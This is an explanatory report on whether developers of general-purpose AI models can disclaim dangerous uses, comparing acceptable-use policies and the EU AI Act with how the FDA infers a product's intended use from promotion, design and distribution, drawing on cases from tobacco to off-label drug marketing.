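# Can developers of general-purpose AI models disclaim dangerous uses that their own promotion and design invite?

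## What does a developer disclaim, and why does intended use matter?

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and was not built for any single application. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Each can draft a wedding speech, find a fault in a computer program or explain how a virus enters a cell. The most capable general-purpose models available at a given time are called frontier models. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", as quoted on a European Commission question-and-answer page.

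Some of those tasks are dangerous, and developers forbid them in writing. They also advertise their models, publish examples of customer uses, choose features and default settings, and send out sales staff. Together, these make up the product's positioning, which can point towards a use that the written terms forbid. For instance, a developer might forbid medical advice in its terms but run an advertisement in which a patient asks the chatbot about her blood test. Drug and device regulators have dealt with such conflicts for decades. AI developers face a newer question about when a regulator or court may look past the written restriction and decide for itself what the product is for.

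### The acceptable-use policy as a legal document

Developers usually set out the restriction in an acceptable-use policy, the part of their terms that lists what users may not do with the model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Website operators, cloud companies and public libraries all had such policies before developers sold access to chatbots.

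OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November 2026, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in effect since 12 November, users may not "exploit vulnerabilities in systems, networks, or applications without authorization" from the owner. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars content that facilitates spam, phishing or malware. Because Anthropic's clause depends on permission, the same request can break the rule when an intruder types it but not when a security tester hired by the owner does.

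A list of forbidden uses has no legal force by itself. Klyman explains that developers make it binding by writing it into the terms of service or, where users can download the model, into the copyright licence. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for example, require individual users to comply with the usage policies as a condition of access. A model card, the information sheet that developers publish alongside a model, often names uses that the developer considers out of scope, but it is not an enforceable contract, and licences and terms of service seldom refer to it. For models that anyone can download, where this matters most, the restrictions in a model card are closer to advice unless the licence repeats them. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 265 model cards and similar files and found that their writers concentrated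 on describing ethical problems and restricting use cases.

The usual penalty for a breach is loss of access. Anthropic used to reserve the right to suspend users if it learned of a violation, but since November 2026 it has needed only to suspect one (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). Developers can also waive their own bans. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners, and Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some government customers. Where a developer has signed such an exception, its public ban is poor evidence of how it intends that customer to use the model.

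An acceptable-use policy governs the user, but the model may still be able to do what the policy forbids. Preventing those uses requires safeguards such as refusals, filters, identity checks and monitoring. Klyman uses a separate term, "model behavior policy", for the rules on how the model itself behaves. A developer can implement these rules by training the model to refuse or by filtering its answers.

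### Intent, knowledge, foreseeability and capability

Arguments about misuse often fail to distinguish between what a seller intends, what it knows, what it could foresee and what its product can do. Cream chargers illustrate the differences. They are small steel cartridges of nitrous oxide that cooks use to whip cream. Some people inhale the gas to get high, and dentists use it to sedate patients. Suppose a kitchen shop sells chargers by the box, with "for culinary use only" on the label.

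Intent is the purpose the shop's owner means the chargers to serve. If she stocks them for home bakers, the intended use is whipping cream, even if a few customers use them for something else. Others have to infer her intent from what she says and does. Party balloons next to the till, or an advertisement aimed at festival-goers, would suggest that she intends a different use from the one on the label.

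A seller's knowledge is what she is actually aware of, and it comes in degrees. She may have read that some people inhale the gas from the chargers she sells. She may also know that the man who buys six boxes every Friday inhales it, because he told her. Neither fact means that she wants anyone to inhale it, and she might be glad to lose his business. But selling to him is much harder to excuse than selling to a stranger.

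Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable shopkeeper in the same position would expect. If an owner never follows the news and doesn't know that anyone inhales the product, the misuse is still foreseeable, and she ought to have found out.

The cartridge's capability does not depend on its owner. The gas intoxicates anyone who breathes enough of it, whatever the owner intended, knew or expected.

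Capability alone does not establish intent, or every grocer who stocks chargers would intend to sell them as drugs. A sincere denial of intent does not settle the other three questions either. Nor are the four ideas nested, since the seller of a sham cancer cure intends a use that the product cannot serve. Evidence of one can still help to prove another. If an owner knows about the Friday customer, orders extra stock for him and starts opening late on Fridays, an outsider has some reason to doubt the label. Much of the legal dispute is about how far that kind of inference may go.

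The same distinctions apply to an AI developer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* opens by stating an intent to stop people from using the company's products "to create or contribute to real-world harm". As for knowledge, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports new patterns of misuse over the past year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. It describes state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic therefore knew, at least after the event, that customers had misused its products, but that does not show that it wanted their business, and it cited the cases as grounds for revising its rules. Developers learn of misuse largely by monitoring, so a rule that treated all such knowledge as proof of intent would reward developers that don't monitor.

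A developer can prohibit a use to deny that it intended it, but the prohibition is also evidence that the developer foresaw the use. A company that bans work on chemical weapons has evidently considered that someone might try it, so it would be difficult for the company to claim later that it was surprised.

Changing the terms of use does not change what a model can do. To do that, a developer has to alter the model or the system around it. Klyman cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, an earlier model, in which the company described removing some content that violated its policies from the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. Measures like these reduce what users can get from the product even if they ignore the terms.

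### Three jobs for one disclaimer

A disclaimer is a seller's statement that a product is not meant for a certain use, or that buyers may not use it that way. Sellers use disclaimers to set contract terms with the user, keep a product out of a regulatory category and defend themselves against liability for harm. Different people decide whether a disclaimer is effective for each purpose.

The disclaimer is strongest as a contract term. OpenAI's terms let the company suspend or close the account of anyone who breaches them or the usage policies. A user who wrote malware with the model would struggle to keep his account by pointing to an advertisement about how well it writes code. But a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, and Anthropic applies its policy even to the end users of other companies' products that run on Claude, many of whom will never have seen it. In practice,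 Anthropic has to rely mainly on the company that built the product to hold those users to the policy.

A disclaimer can also be aimed at regulators, to keep a product out of a regulatory category. Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose can make it high-risk, which brings it under the strictest duties short of a ban. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system falls into this category if its provider, the company that places it on the market under its own name, intends it as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or vehicles, or for a purpose on the Act's list, which includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing. Systems with a listed purpose are excepted if they pose no significant risk. A provider that rules out hiring decisions may therefore escape the high-risk duties altogether, as well as gaining control over its users.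 Lawmakers have postponed the duties for listed purposes until 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

Disclaiming a use requires different wording from a contract. OpenAI forbids users to automate high-stakes actions in employment, credit and insurance "without human review". Customers can follow that instruction, but it is much less effective as a statement that the product is not for hiring, because it allows them to use the product for hiring if a human reviews the result.

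OpenAI's terms also limit its liability. They provide the services "as is" and disclaim several warranties, including "fitness for a particular purpose", a promise that the product suits the buyer's intended use. They cap the company's total liability under the terms at 100 dollars or the amount the user paid over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. OpenAI acknowledges that these provisions apply only as far as the law permits and that some countries and states do not allow them. The provisions also assume that the claimant accepted the terms, which someone whom a user defrauded or injured with the model's help did not do. Against that person the developer needs another argument, perhaps that the user who caused the harm broke the rules, and the victim can reply that the developer foresaw such users. OpenAI requires business users to reimburse it for third parties' claims arising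 from their use, but this does not reduce the victim's claim.

A disclaimer can thus succeed at one of these jobs and fail at another. If the shop also makes "for culinary use only" a condition of sale, the owner may refuse to serve the Friday customer again, so the disclaimer works as a contract term. But if she keeps balloons by the till, a drug regulator may well disregard it. If she removes the balloons, the regulator may accept that she sells kitchen supplies, yet the family of a teenager who collapsed after inhaling the gas could still argue that she should have expected it and given a proper warning. Conversely, a line in a model card may bind no user and still help show a regulator what the developer meant the model to be for.

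### Why regulators ask about purpose

Regulators often choose not to regulate objects by what they can do, even though that would spare them the difficulty of proving intent. The charger sold in a kitchen shop contains the same gas that dentists use, so a rule based on capability would make a grocer meet the standards for an anaesthetic in order to sell something for desserts. If regulators waited for harm instead, dental patients would be unprotected until one of them was hurt. Regulators can ask about purpose before the sale, and a rule tied to purpose leaves the harmless sale alone. It also assigns the testing to a company that can do it. A company that supplies dentists can test purity and dose because it knows how the gas will be used on patients, while a grocer has no particular reason to run those tests and doesn't know how.

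A test based on purpose has a weakness, because the seller states the purpose and has an incentive to state a convenient one. If the label settled the question, the dental supplier could print "for culinary use only" on its cylinders and change nothing else. Legal systems that rely on purpose therefore look beyond the seller's declaration. Under US drug and device law, intended use is judged from outward evidence, an approach known as objective intent. The EU definition of intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, includes "promotional or sales materials and statements" as well as instructions and technical documentation.

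### A product offered for everything

Judging a product by its intended use works best when the product has an identifiable purpose. A cream charger's purpose is fairly easy to see because it fits a cream dispenser and is sold alongside whisks. It is harder to identify a purpose for a general chatbot, which presents the user with an empty text box. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) describes intended purpose as a concept from product safety law that fits awkwardly with systems such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which have no single aim.

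A regulator has two simple ways to define the intended use of a general-purpose product, and both are bad. It could treat a product offered for everything as intended for everything, including hiring and diagnosis. Every general chatbot would then fall into every strict category, and the purpose test would no longer protect harmless sales, as it is meant to. Or the regulator could treat the product as intended only for the uses its seller lists. The seller could then avoid any strict category by adding one sentence to its terms, no matter how many customers used the product for the excluded purpose.

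Under the EU's AI Act, a developer cannot use a disclaimer to keep its model from being classed as general-purpose, because the definition depends on what the model can do, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". But the high-risk category applies to AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models, and it still depends on a system's intended purpose. The Commission published draft guidelines on the category in May 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) highlights their treatment of systems "not clearly limited to exclude high-risk uses", such as general-purpose systems. Under that approach, a system's classification depends heavily on what counts as a clear limit.

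The surrounding evidence also matters more for a general-purpose model than for ordinary goods. A regulator can infer a charger's purpose from its shape and where a shop displays it, and the seller's words cannot easily override that evidence. Most of the evidence of a general-purpose model's purpose comes from what the developer produces, including the acceptable-use policy, advertisements, worked examples and features. Different departments often produce this material, so the lawyers' description of the product may not match the sales team's.

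## How does the US Food and Drug Administration infer intended use when the label says otherwise?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices. When a seller prints one purpose on the label but pursues another, the agency starts from a statutory definition, determines what the seller intends, and applies the legal duties that follow.

### From definition to duty

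The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a drug largely by its purpose. The term covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". It also covers anything other than food that a seller intends to change the body's structure or function, and the definition of a device is similar. Whether the Act covers a substance can therefore depend on what its seller intends. In the preamble to its current rule, published in the Federal Register (2021), the FDA notes that liquid silicone for industrial use is outside its jurisdiction. But the government prosecuted a clinic operator who injected silicone to enlarge clients' breasts and buttocks, and the evidence of intended use included clients' testimony about what the operator had told them.

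The Act doesn't specify how to establish a seller's intent. The FDA does so in two almost identical regulations, 21 CFR 201.128 for drugs and 21 CFR 801.4 for devices. Both define intended use as the "objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling of an article". In two criminal trials that the FDA cites, *United States v. Carlson* and *United States v. Dessart*, judges explained this standard by telling jurors to decide what use a reasonable person would think the seller had in mind, given all the relevant information. The judge in *Dessart* added that jurors did not have to accept the seller's own statements if other evidence contradicted them.

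Once the FDA has inferred a medical use, the product must meet the legal requirements for drugs. If experts do not generally recognise it as safe and effective for that use, it is a new drug, and nobody may ship it across state lines without FDA approval. The labelling must also give "adequate directions for use". A seller who has insisted that the product is not a drug will have neither the approval nor the directions, so the finding of intent usually decides the case. If the FDA has already approved the product for another medical use, the manufacturer needs a further approval for the new one.

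These duties can also fall on someone other than the manufacturer. Under the regulations, a product's intended uses may change after it leaves the factory, and a distributor who intends a different use must supply labelling for that use. If a wholesaler sends cream chargers to several kitchen shops and one of them starts marketing the gas for inhaling, the new duty falls on that shop.

### Words, design and circumstances

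The regulations list the seller's expressions, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution as evidence of intent. One of these may be enough, or the FDA may have to combine several.

The FDA can infer intended use from expressions such as labels, advertisements and spoken remarks, and an implied claim is enough. In the 2021 preamble, the FDA gives the example of a device named "CardioCalm", whose name alone implies an effect on the heart. An earlier draft of the rule, FDA's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2020), lists product names such as "Shroomz" and "e-Cialis", as well as an instruction to take a product 30 to 45 minutes before sex.

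To illustrate design, the agency uses a hypothetical spacer, a device that releases a liquid. The manufacturer names one liquid but sizes the holes for a thicker one with a different active ingredient. To illustrate composition, the agency uses a real product, Pets Smellfree, a feed additive that contained the antibiotic chlortetracycline and was marketed as making animals smell better. An appeals court held that the additive was a drug, and relied heavily on expert testimony about how the antibiotic reduced bacteria in the animals' mouths and digestive systems.

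Some companies objected that evidence of this kind would discourage them from making products with several possible uses. The FDA disagreed, and gave the example of device software with a locked function. The agency may leave that function out of its review, but the company needs authorisation before unlocking it. A capability that customers cannot reach is therefore not necessarily an intended use. Jeffrey Shapiro, a lawyer who writes on device regulation, raised a narrower objection in *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021). When the FDA reviews certain devices before sale, the Act limits it to the uses on the proposed label. Shapiro argues that the agency should not clear a design on that basis and later treat the same design as proof of an unlawful purpose.

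The way a product is distributed can show its intended use even when the manufacturer denies that use. After the government found a batch of latex surgeons' gloves in a rodent-infested store, the manufacturer argued that it did not intend them for medical procedures. The court noted that the manufacturer's only customer was the US government, which bought gloves solely for medical use, and that the cornstarch stored with the gloves was a type used only with medical gloves. In other cases, the FDA has used shipping orders, internal memoranda, remarks in training sessions and the use of private email addresses as evidence of intended use. When one importer deleted references to the amount of a psychoactive ingredient from its website and blog, the agency treated the pattern of deletions as an attempt to hide what the product was for.

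The FDA looks beyond promotional claims to infer intended use, though sellers have long argued that only those claims should count. It notes that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed", and that its own regulation has referred to the circumstances of distribution since 1952. It also argues that a rule limited to claims would let any seller escape regulation by omitting them or printing false ones. The agency accepts that claims matter most when a product has little effect on the body. Honey, for example, legally became a drug when a seller promoted it as a cure-all, whereas synthetic marijuana has a drug's effects whether or not anyone advertises them.

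Past practice partly supports the sellers. Discussing the rule's older wording, The National Law Review observes that courts have determined intended use by the manufacturer's claims, with very limited exceptions in cases with unusual facts, and it quotes the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, saying much the same. The FDA replies that few courts, if any, have excluded other evidence because it was not promotional. Both statements can be true. Most sellers who want customers for a use will say something about it, so the dispute matters mainly for sellers who are careful to say nothing.

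### The dispute over knowledge

Doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for a purpose that the FDA has not approved. Manufacturers can often see this off-label use in their own sales figures. For decades, the last sentence of the regulations made that knowledge risky. If a manufacturer knew, or had facts that would give it notice, that buyers would use its product for a purpose other than the one it was offered for, the manufacturer had to provide adequate labelling for that other use.

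Manufacturers saw that, on this reading, a company would break the law merely by learning that doctors were using its product off-label and continuing to fill their orders. Adding directions for those uses to the label would turn the approved product into a new drug, which nobody may sell without approval. Shapiro considered it "especially problematic" to criminalise such sales when the off-label uses were themselves lawful.

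In September 2015 the FDA proposed to delete the sentence, calling this a clarification of its existing practice. The final rule of January 2017 instead kept the sentence in a different form, requiring new labelling "if the totality of the evidence establishes that a manufacturer objectively intends" an unapproved use. The agency meant to rule out liability for merely knowing of an unapproved use while remaining free to consider any relevant evidence. In a petition the following month, industry groups argued that "totality of the evidence" was a new and unsupported legal standard, adopted without fair notice. The agency postponed the amendment twice and then, in March 2018, indefinitely, so the 2017 wording never took effect.

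The FDA made a second proposal in September 2020 and largely adopted it in the rule that took effect on 1 September 2021. The rule removed the old sentence and added a proviso. Under the proviso, a company's knowledge that health care providers use its approved product off-label is not enough on its own to show that the company intends that use. The device regulation in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still contained the proviso in July 2026.

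Some companies then wanted the FDA to delete the word "solely", so that their knowledge of off-label use could never count against them. The agency refused, and it still treats such knowledge as relevant when there is other evidence of intent. Shapiro, who had also wanted the word deleted, thought the government probably could not build a case on such knowledge unless there was also significant unlawful promotion.

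The FDA's examples from 2020 show that even a little conduct beyond knowing about an unapproved use may matter. If a company sells a drug approved only for adults, notices that many children's clinics are ordering it, and gives its sales staff no instructions about those clinics, that alone does not establish that it intends the drug for children. But if its sales staff repeatedly visit a doctor whose patients are all outside the approved group, and leave large quantities of free samples, the visits are evidence of intent because the company has acted on much the same knowledge. A chief executive showing colleagues a sales forecast that includes an unapproved use is also not enough without other evidence, at least where that use is already the accepted standard of care.

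The 2021 rule also contains a less conspicuous change that works against sellers. The older text referred to a product "offered and used" for an unlabelled purpose with the seller's knowledge. King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Intended Use Regulations* shows that the FDA replaced "and" with "or". On its face, the new wording lets the agency cite a use the seller knew about, even if the seller never offered the product for it. One commenter asked the FDA to remove the reference to use because manufacturers do not control what doctors do. The agency kept it, reasoning that the relevant fact is what the manufacturer knows. It maintains that none of the revisions changed its policy.

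The proviso covers only products that a company may already lawfully sell for at least one medical use, such as approved drugs, devices that the FDA has cleared or authorised, and low-risk devices exempt from notification. It does not cover dietary supplements, ordinary foods, cosmetics or other products without a lawful medical use. It also refers only to what health care providers do, so it does not protect a shop that knows its customers are inhaling the gas from its cream chargers. For products with no approved medical use, the FDA lists their known use, medical or recreational, as evidence in its own right.

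This difference follows from the reason for the proviso. A doctor who prescribes off-label exercises medical judgment about a particular patient, and the FDA generally tries not to interfere with that. Nobody exercises such judgment when a company sells a cough-medicine ingredient for recreational use, as the defendant in *United States v. Johnson* did. Five of his customers died in the four months his business operated. He pleaded guilty, and the appeals court upheld his 77-month sentence, stressing that he had kept selling even though he knew more customers might die.

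A general-purpose AI model is closer to the products outside the proviso, because no regulator has approved it for a particular use and people usually use it without going through a licensed professional. A developer that used the FDA's approach as a defence could not treat its knowledge of misuse as irrelevant, although the regulations do not make such knowledge conclusive.

### Tobacco and foreseeable use

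Foreseeability is weaker evidence of intent than knowledge. The FDA's long dispute over cigarettes came closest to testing whether foreseeability can be enough to show intent.

In 1977 the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health and 13 other petitioners asked the FDA to regulate cigarettes containing nicotine as drugs. They pointed out that smokers use cigarettes to affect their bodies, which seemed to match the statutory definition of a drug. The FDA commissioner, Donald Kennedy, refused, replying that smokers' purposes were not evidence of the manufacturers' intent and that the agency had acted against cigarettes only when their sellers made health claims.

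In *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld his decision. Judge Tamm, writing for the court, accepted that consumers' behaviour could be relevant, but only if it was strong enough to support an inference about the seller. Where it was the only evidence, consumers had to use the product "predominantly and in fact nearly exclusively" for the purpose in question. The petitioners had not shown this about smokers and, the judge thought, arguably never could. They had also offered no other evidence of what the manufacturers intended. The court deferred to the agency's long-standing view, so its ruling did not prevent the FDA from changing its position later.

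Tamm drew on two earlier cases that sellers had won. In 1952 a court refused to let the Federal Trade Commission treat Liggett & Myers cigarettes as drugs under an identically worded definition. The court reasoned that anything that stimulates the senses affects the body to some degree, and that Congress could not have meant to cover all of it. In the other case, from 1974, a health-food trade association challenged the FDA for inferring from the size of the doses that high-dose vitamins were for treating disease. Judge Henry Friendly agreed that a court could look behind a misleading "nutritional" label to find a therapeutic purpose, but he required "something more than demonstrated uselessness as a food for most people" as evidence of that purpose.

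Government lawyers had also recognised that a literal reading went too far. In 1969 one told a Senate subcommittee that protective sprays such as Mace were not drugs, although they plainly affect the body. He supposed that pistols and bullets, too, were "intended to affect the function or structure of the body".

In 1996 the FDA reversed its position on cigarettes and argued that it could establish intent from foreseeable use, from what consumers actually did, and from the manufacturers' statements, knowledge and actions. In a statement reproduced by FindLaw, the agency explained that since the 1980 ruling, scientists had come to agree that nicotine was addictive, and thousands of pages of internal company documents had become public. Those documents gave the FDA evidence of what the companies had planned, so foreseeability was only part of its case, and the case would have been a poor test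 of whether foreseeability alone was enough.

In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether intended use depends on promotional claims. Five justices held instead that Congress had not given the FDA authority over tobacco products as customarily sold. They reasoned that if cigarettes were drugs or devices, the agency would have had to ban them as unsafe, yet Congress had passed tobacco laws on the assumption that they would remain on sale. An FDA commissioner had made much the same point to the Senate in 1972. The four dissenting justices would have accepted the FDA's broader reading of intended use, but their dissent is not binding. Congress gave the agency separate powers over tobacco in 2009, so the issue no longer had to be settled for cigarettes.

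Therefore, no court in this line of cases has endorsed foreseeability alone as proof of intended use, and the current regulations refer instead to the seller's knowledge. The 1980 test would be hard to meet for a general-purpose model, because misuse by a small minority of users would fall far short of near-exclusive use. But the test applies only when there is no other evidence of the seller's intent, and a developer provides such evidence by advertising the forbidden use or building features for it.

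### Labels that courts disregarded

The best-known statement against self-serving labels comes from a dispute about search warrants. *NESCCO, Inc., and Balarama's Enterprises, Inc., Petitioners v. United States of America* (1986), a Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court, describes how Balarama's Enterprises, a Californian company, sold products labelled "incense" and "not for drug use". In 1983 California obtained an injunction to stop the company selling several anaesthetics that drug users bought as substitutes for cocaine. Police later arrested an employee for possessing cocaine and found about 2,000 of the company's leaflets, which were titled "Cocaine" and described the product as a synthetic substitute. The company's catalogue listed incense under names that suggested the same use. Some labels warned that the contents "may cause stimulation" if swallowed or inhaled, which customers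 could easily have taken as a recommendation.

In *United States of America v. Storage Spaces Designated Nos. "8" and "49"* (1985), the Ninth Circuit upheld the search warrants and wrote that sellers could not use self-serving labels to "mask the vendor's true intent as indicated by the overall circumstances". The FDA has quoted that sentence ever since. The facts made the case easy, because the company's own leaflets contradicted its labels. The government also needed only probable cause for a search, and had no criminal charges pending against the company when it filed its brief.

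Sellers who make no written claims can still reveal their intent by where they sell. On 9 June 2001 an undercover officer bought balloons of nitrous oxide in the car park of a Washington stadium during a rock concert. Prosecutors charged the sellers with distributing misbranded prescription drugs. A magistrate dismissed the cases because she thought the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act did not reach individuals selling on the street. When the government appealed, the sellers argued that the gas could not be a drug because the balloons had no labels and they had made no claims.

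In *U.S. v. Travia* (2001), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument. The judge reasoned that labelling was only one source of evidence and that, if the allegations were true, "the environment provided the necessary information between buyer and seller". The missing labels might even strengthen the case, since they suggested that the defendants were selling a mind-altering product without a prescription. The ruling reinstated the charges without deciding whether the sellers were guilty, but it shows that a seller gains little by staying silent if customers can tell from the setting what the product is for.

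Another nitrous oxide case resembles the example of the kitchen shop with balloons by the till. A man named Teiman sold cream chargers through a website called bongmart.com and marked them "For Food Use Only". Before trial, prosecutors planned to show that he intended the gas as a drug despite the marking, knew that people commonly used the cartridges to get high, and had customers who did so. FDA agents had searched his business in Arizona and seized boxes of chargers along with balloons and gas dispensers. FDA (2001) reported that he also sold bongs and was sentenced to 15 months in prison. Because cream chargers have an ordinary use, the product itself proved little about his intent, but the rest of his stock made it hard to believe that he was supplying cooks.

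Juries have also convicted sellers who relied on disclaimers. In *Carlson*, the defendants owned or worked at a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, that sold synthetic drugs as incense, potpourri and bath salts, labeled "not for human consumption". They knew that customers bought the products to get high, and the jury convicted them all of distributing misbranded drugs. In *Dessart*, the defendant's website offered steroids and the active ingredients of Viagra, Cialis and Levitra "for research only". The jury convicted him on all 23 counts. These verdicts carry more weight than the search-warrant ruling because the prosecutors had to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt.

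### Weight-loss drugs "for research use only"

Disclaimers that limit products to research use are now common on websites that sell unapproved weight-loss drugs. On 31 March 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to one Californian seller (FDA, *Gram Peptides*, 2026). The company offered tirzepatide, the active ingredient of an approved weight-loss injection, and retatrutide, which was still in clinical trials. It labelled the products "Research Use Only" and "not intended for human consumption, medical use, or veterinary use".

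The agency disregarded these words and quoted the company's product pages. One page said retatrutide had "significant potential for reducing body weight". Another, under the heading "Benefits", described tirzepatide as "Studied for its ability to lower glucose". Some of this language is ambiguous, because a genuine laboratory supplier might also summarise scientists' findings about a compound. The seller could argue that it had done only that.

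Gram Peptides' third product made that argument much harder to believe. It was bacteriostatic water for injection, a sterile liquid that users mix with powdered peptides before injecting them. The FDA reasoned that selling the water alongside the peptides showed that the company intended customers to inject the two together. It concluded that the water was itself a drug, without quoting any health claim for it. The combination looks more like a kit for home users, though a laboratory might have its own reasons to buy sterile water.

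In April, RAPS (2026), a regulatory affairs association, reported that the FDA had used almost the same wording to reject the disclaimer of another seller, Prime Sciences. *FDA Turns Up the Heat on GLP 1 Dupes*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, discusses several of the letters and concludes that a research label does not protect a company whose advertising and distribution show that it intends the product as a drug. FDA's *Royal Peptides LLC* (2026) and FDA's *TXP Innovations LLC dba Tex Peptides* (2026) are letters the agency sent on 24 August to two more peptide sellers, one in Florida and one in Texas.

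A warning letter states the FDA's view of the law, and no judge has tested the evidence at that stage. Gram Peptides had 15 working days to correct the violations or explain why it disagreed. The *Dessart* verdict suggests that the agency would have a good chance in court, but a case would have to reach court first. The consumer group Public Citizen counted 14 warning letters since 2024 to companies that sold retatrutide and advertised its supposed health benefits. In May 2026, 11 of the 14 were still advertising retatrutide or other unapproved peptide drugs, and eight were still selling retatrutide.

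## How did prosecutors prove off-label promotion?

The peptide sellers had no approval for the drugs they sold, but the largest US cases about intended use involved approved products that manufacturers marketed for purposes the FDA had not approved. Selling an approved drug is lawful in itself, so prosecutors had to use the company's plans, payments and training to show that it was selling the drug for an unapproved use.

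### Why doctors may prescribe what manufacturers may not promote

Doctors may prescribe devices as well as drugs off-label. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act expressly protects a practitioner's authority to use a lawfully marketed device "for any condition or disease". In *United States v. Facteau*, Judge Lipez (2023) describes this protection as preserving professional discretion while the rules on manufacturers keep devices reasonably safe and effective. The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) notes that off-label use may be most common among patients whose disease has no proven treatment or who have already tried every approved one.

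This freedom has limits. Cooley's *Fourth Circuit Ruling Guts the Practice of Medicine Defense in FDA Cases* (2025) reports on a doctor who repeatedly reused surgical devices approved for one-time use, as part of a $4.7 million Medicare fraud. The appeals court upheld the doctor's conviction under the Act.

Lawmakers restrict the manufacturer because proof that a product works for one purpose is little evidence that it works for another. The FDA gives the example that many doctors once believed heart attack patients would live longer if drugs suppressed the minor irregular heartbeats that often follow an attack. In a controlled trial, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but mortality rose about two-and-a-half-fold. A doctor treating a few such patients could easily have missed the increase.

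Trials like that are expensive, and a company would have little reason to pay for them if it could win approval for one narrow use and then advertise all the others. The law therefore requires the manufacturer to prove its case to the FDA before advertising a use, but leaves the decision about a particular patient to a doctor, who is supposed to have no stake in the sale. Much of the evidence in the cases below concerns company payments that gave doctors a stake.

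The Act prohibits shipping a product that is "misbranded" or "adulterated", but it does not list off-label promotion as a crime. A product can become misbranded or adulterated if its manufacturer intends a use without the necessary approval, and promotion is evidence of that intended use. A violation is normally a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead.

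Much of the money came from claims under another statute, the False Claims Act, which penalises those who cause others to submit false claims for payment to the government. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, might still pay for a drug that a doctor prescribed for a use the programme did not cover. Prosecutors argued that the manufacturer had caused that false claim by promoting the use. Private individuals can also sue under the Act on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, which gives employees who have seen the sales plans a strong reason to come forward.

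### Neurontin, Bextra and GlaxoSmithKline

In December 1993 the FDA approved Neurontin for epilepsy, but only for use alongside other medicines. Its maker, Warner-Lambert, also promoted it for pain, migraine, bipolar disorder and several other conditions, and as a stand-alone epilepsy treatment, a use the FDA had specifically rejected. The Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million to Resolve Criminal & Civil Health Care* (2004) cites the company's strategic marketing plans as evidence and describes how its staff carried them out. Sales representatives brought up off-label uses with doctors who had not asked about them. "Medical liaisons" promoted the same uses while presenting themselves, often falsely, as scientific experts.

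Warner-Lambert also paid doctors as consultants to attend presentations about these uses, with trips to Hawaii and the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, although the doctors did little or no consulting. It paid other doctors to let a sales representative sit in on patient visits and recommend treatment. When a speaker at one educational event planned to criticise the drug, the company planted people in the audience to ask questions that would make the drug look better.

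The company had also decided not to seek approval for the new uses because it feared that approval would help generic versions of Neurontin compete with a successor drug it was developing. This evidence is particularly damaging because it shows that the company wanted the off-label sales and had a commercial reason to keep the label narrow.

Sales figures are more ambiguous evidence, because doctors can discover a new use without a manufacturer's help. The Department of Veterans Affairs bought $287,000 worth of Neurontin in 1994 and $43.2 million in 2002, but the Department of Justice conceded that not all of the off-label sales resulted from the illegal marketing. Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty to two crimes and pay $430 million: a criminal fine of $240 million, $152 million for losses to Medicaid, and $38 million for harm to consumers and a programme to remedy the effects of the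 marketing. According to CBS News, the case began in 1996, when David Franklin, a former medical liaison, filed a whistleblower suit. He received about $24.6 million.

Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, reached a much larger settlement in 2009, mainly over the painkiller Bextra. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History* states that Pfizer promoted Bextra for several uses and doses that the FDA had declined to approve because of safety concerns. A Pfizer subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to felony misbranding with intent to defraud or mislead. Pfizer and the subsidiary agreed to pay $1.3 billion in criminal penalties and $1 billion to settle civil claims about Bextra and three other drugs.

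The announcement gives little detail about the proof, but other documents supply some. CBS News' *Document Shows Rogue Bextra Operation Inside Pfizer* summarises the charges against Mary Holloway, a regional sales manager. She allegedly forwarded the FDA's refusal letter to other managers and asked them not to show it to their sales representatives. Her team also made up a treatment protocol for pain after gynaecological surgery, at doses the FDA had not approved. Her request about the letter is strong evidence because it shows she knew of the FDA's safety concerns and kept them from the people selling the drug.

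Holloway's lawyers replied that the company had approved of what she did. In CBS News' *Pfizer Exec*, they pointed out that sales teams in several regions collected and circulated such protocols, and that her superiors praised her presentation on them. This defence may have helped her, but it hurt the company by suggesting that the promotion was company policy.

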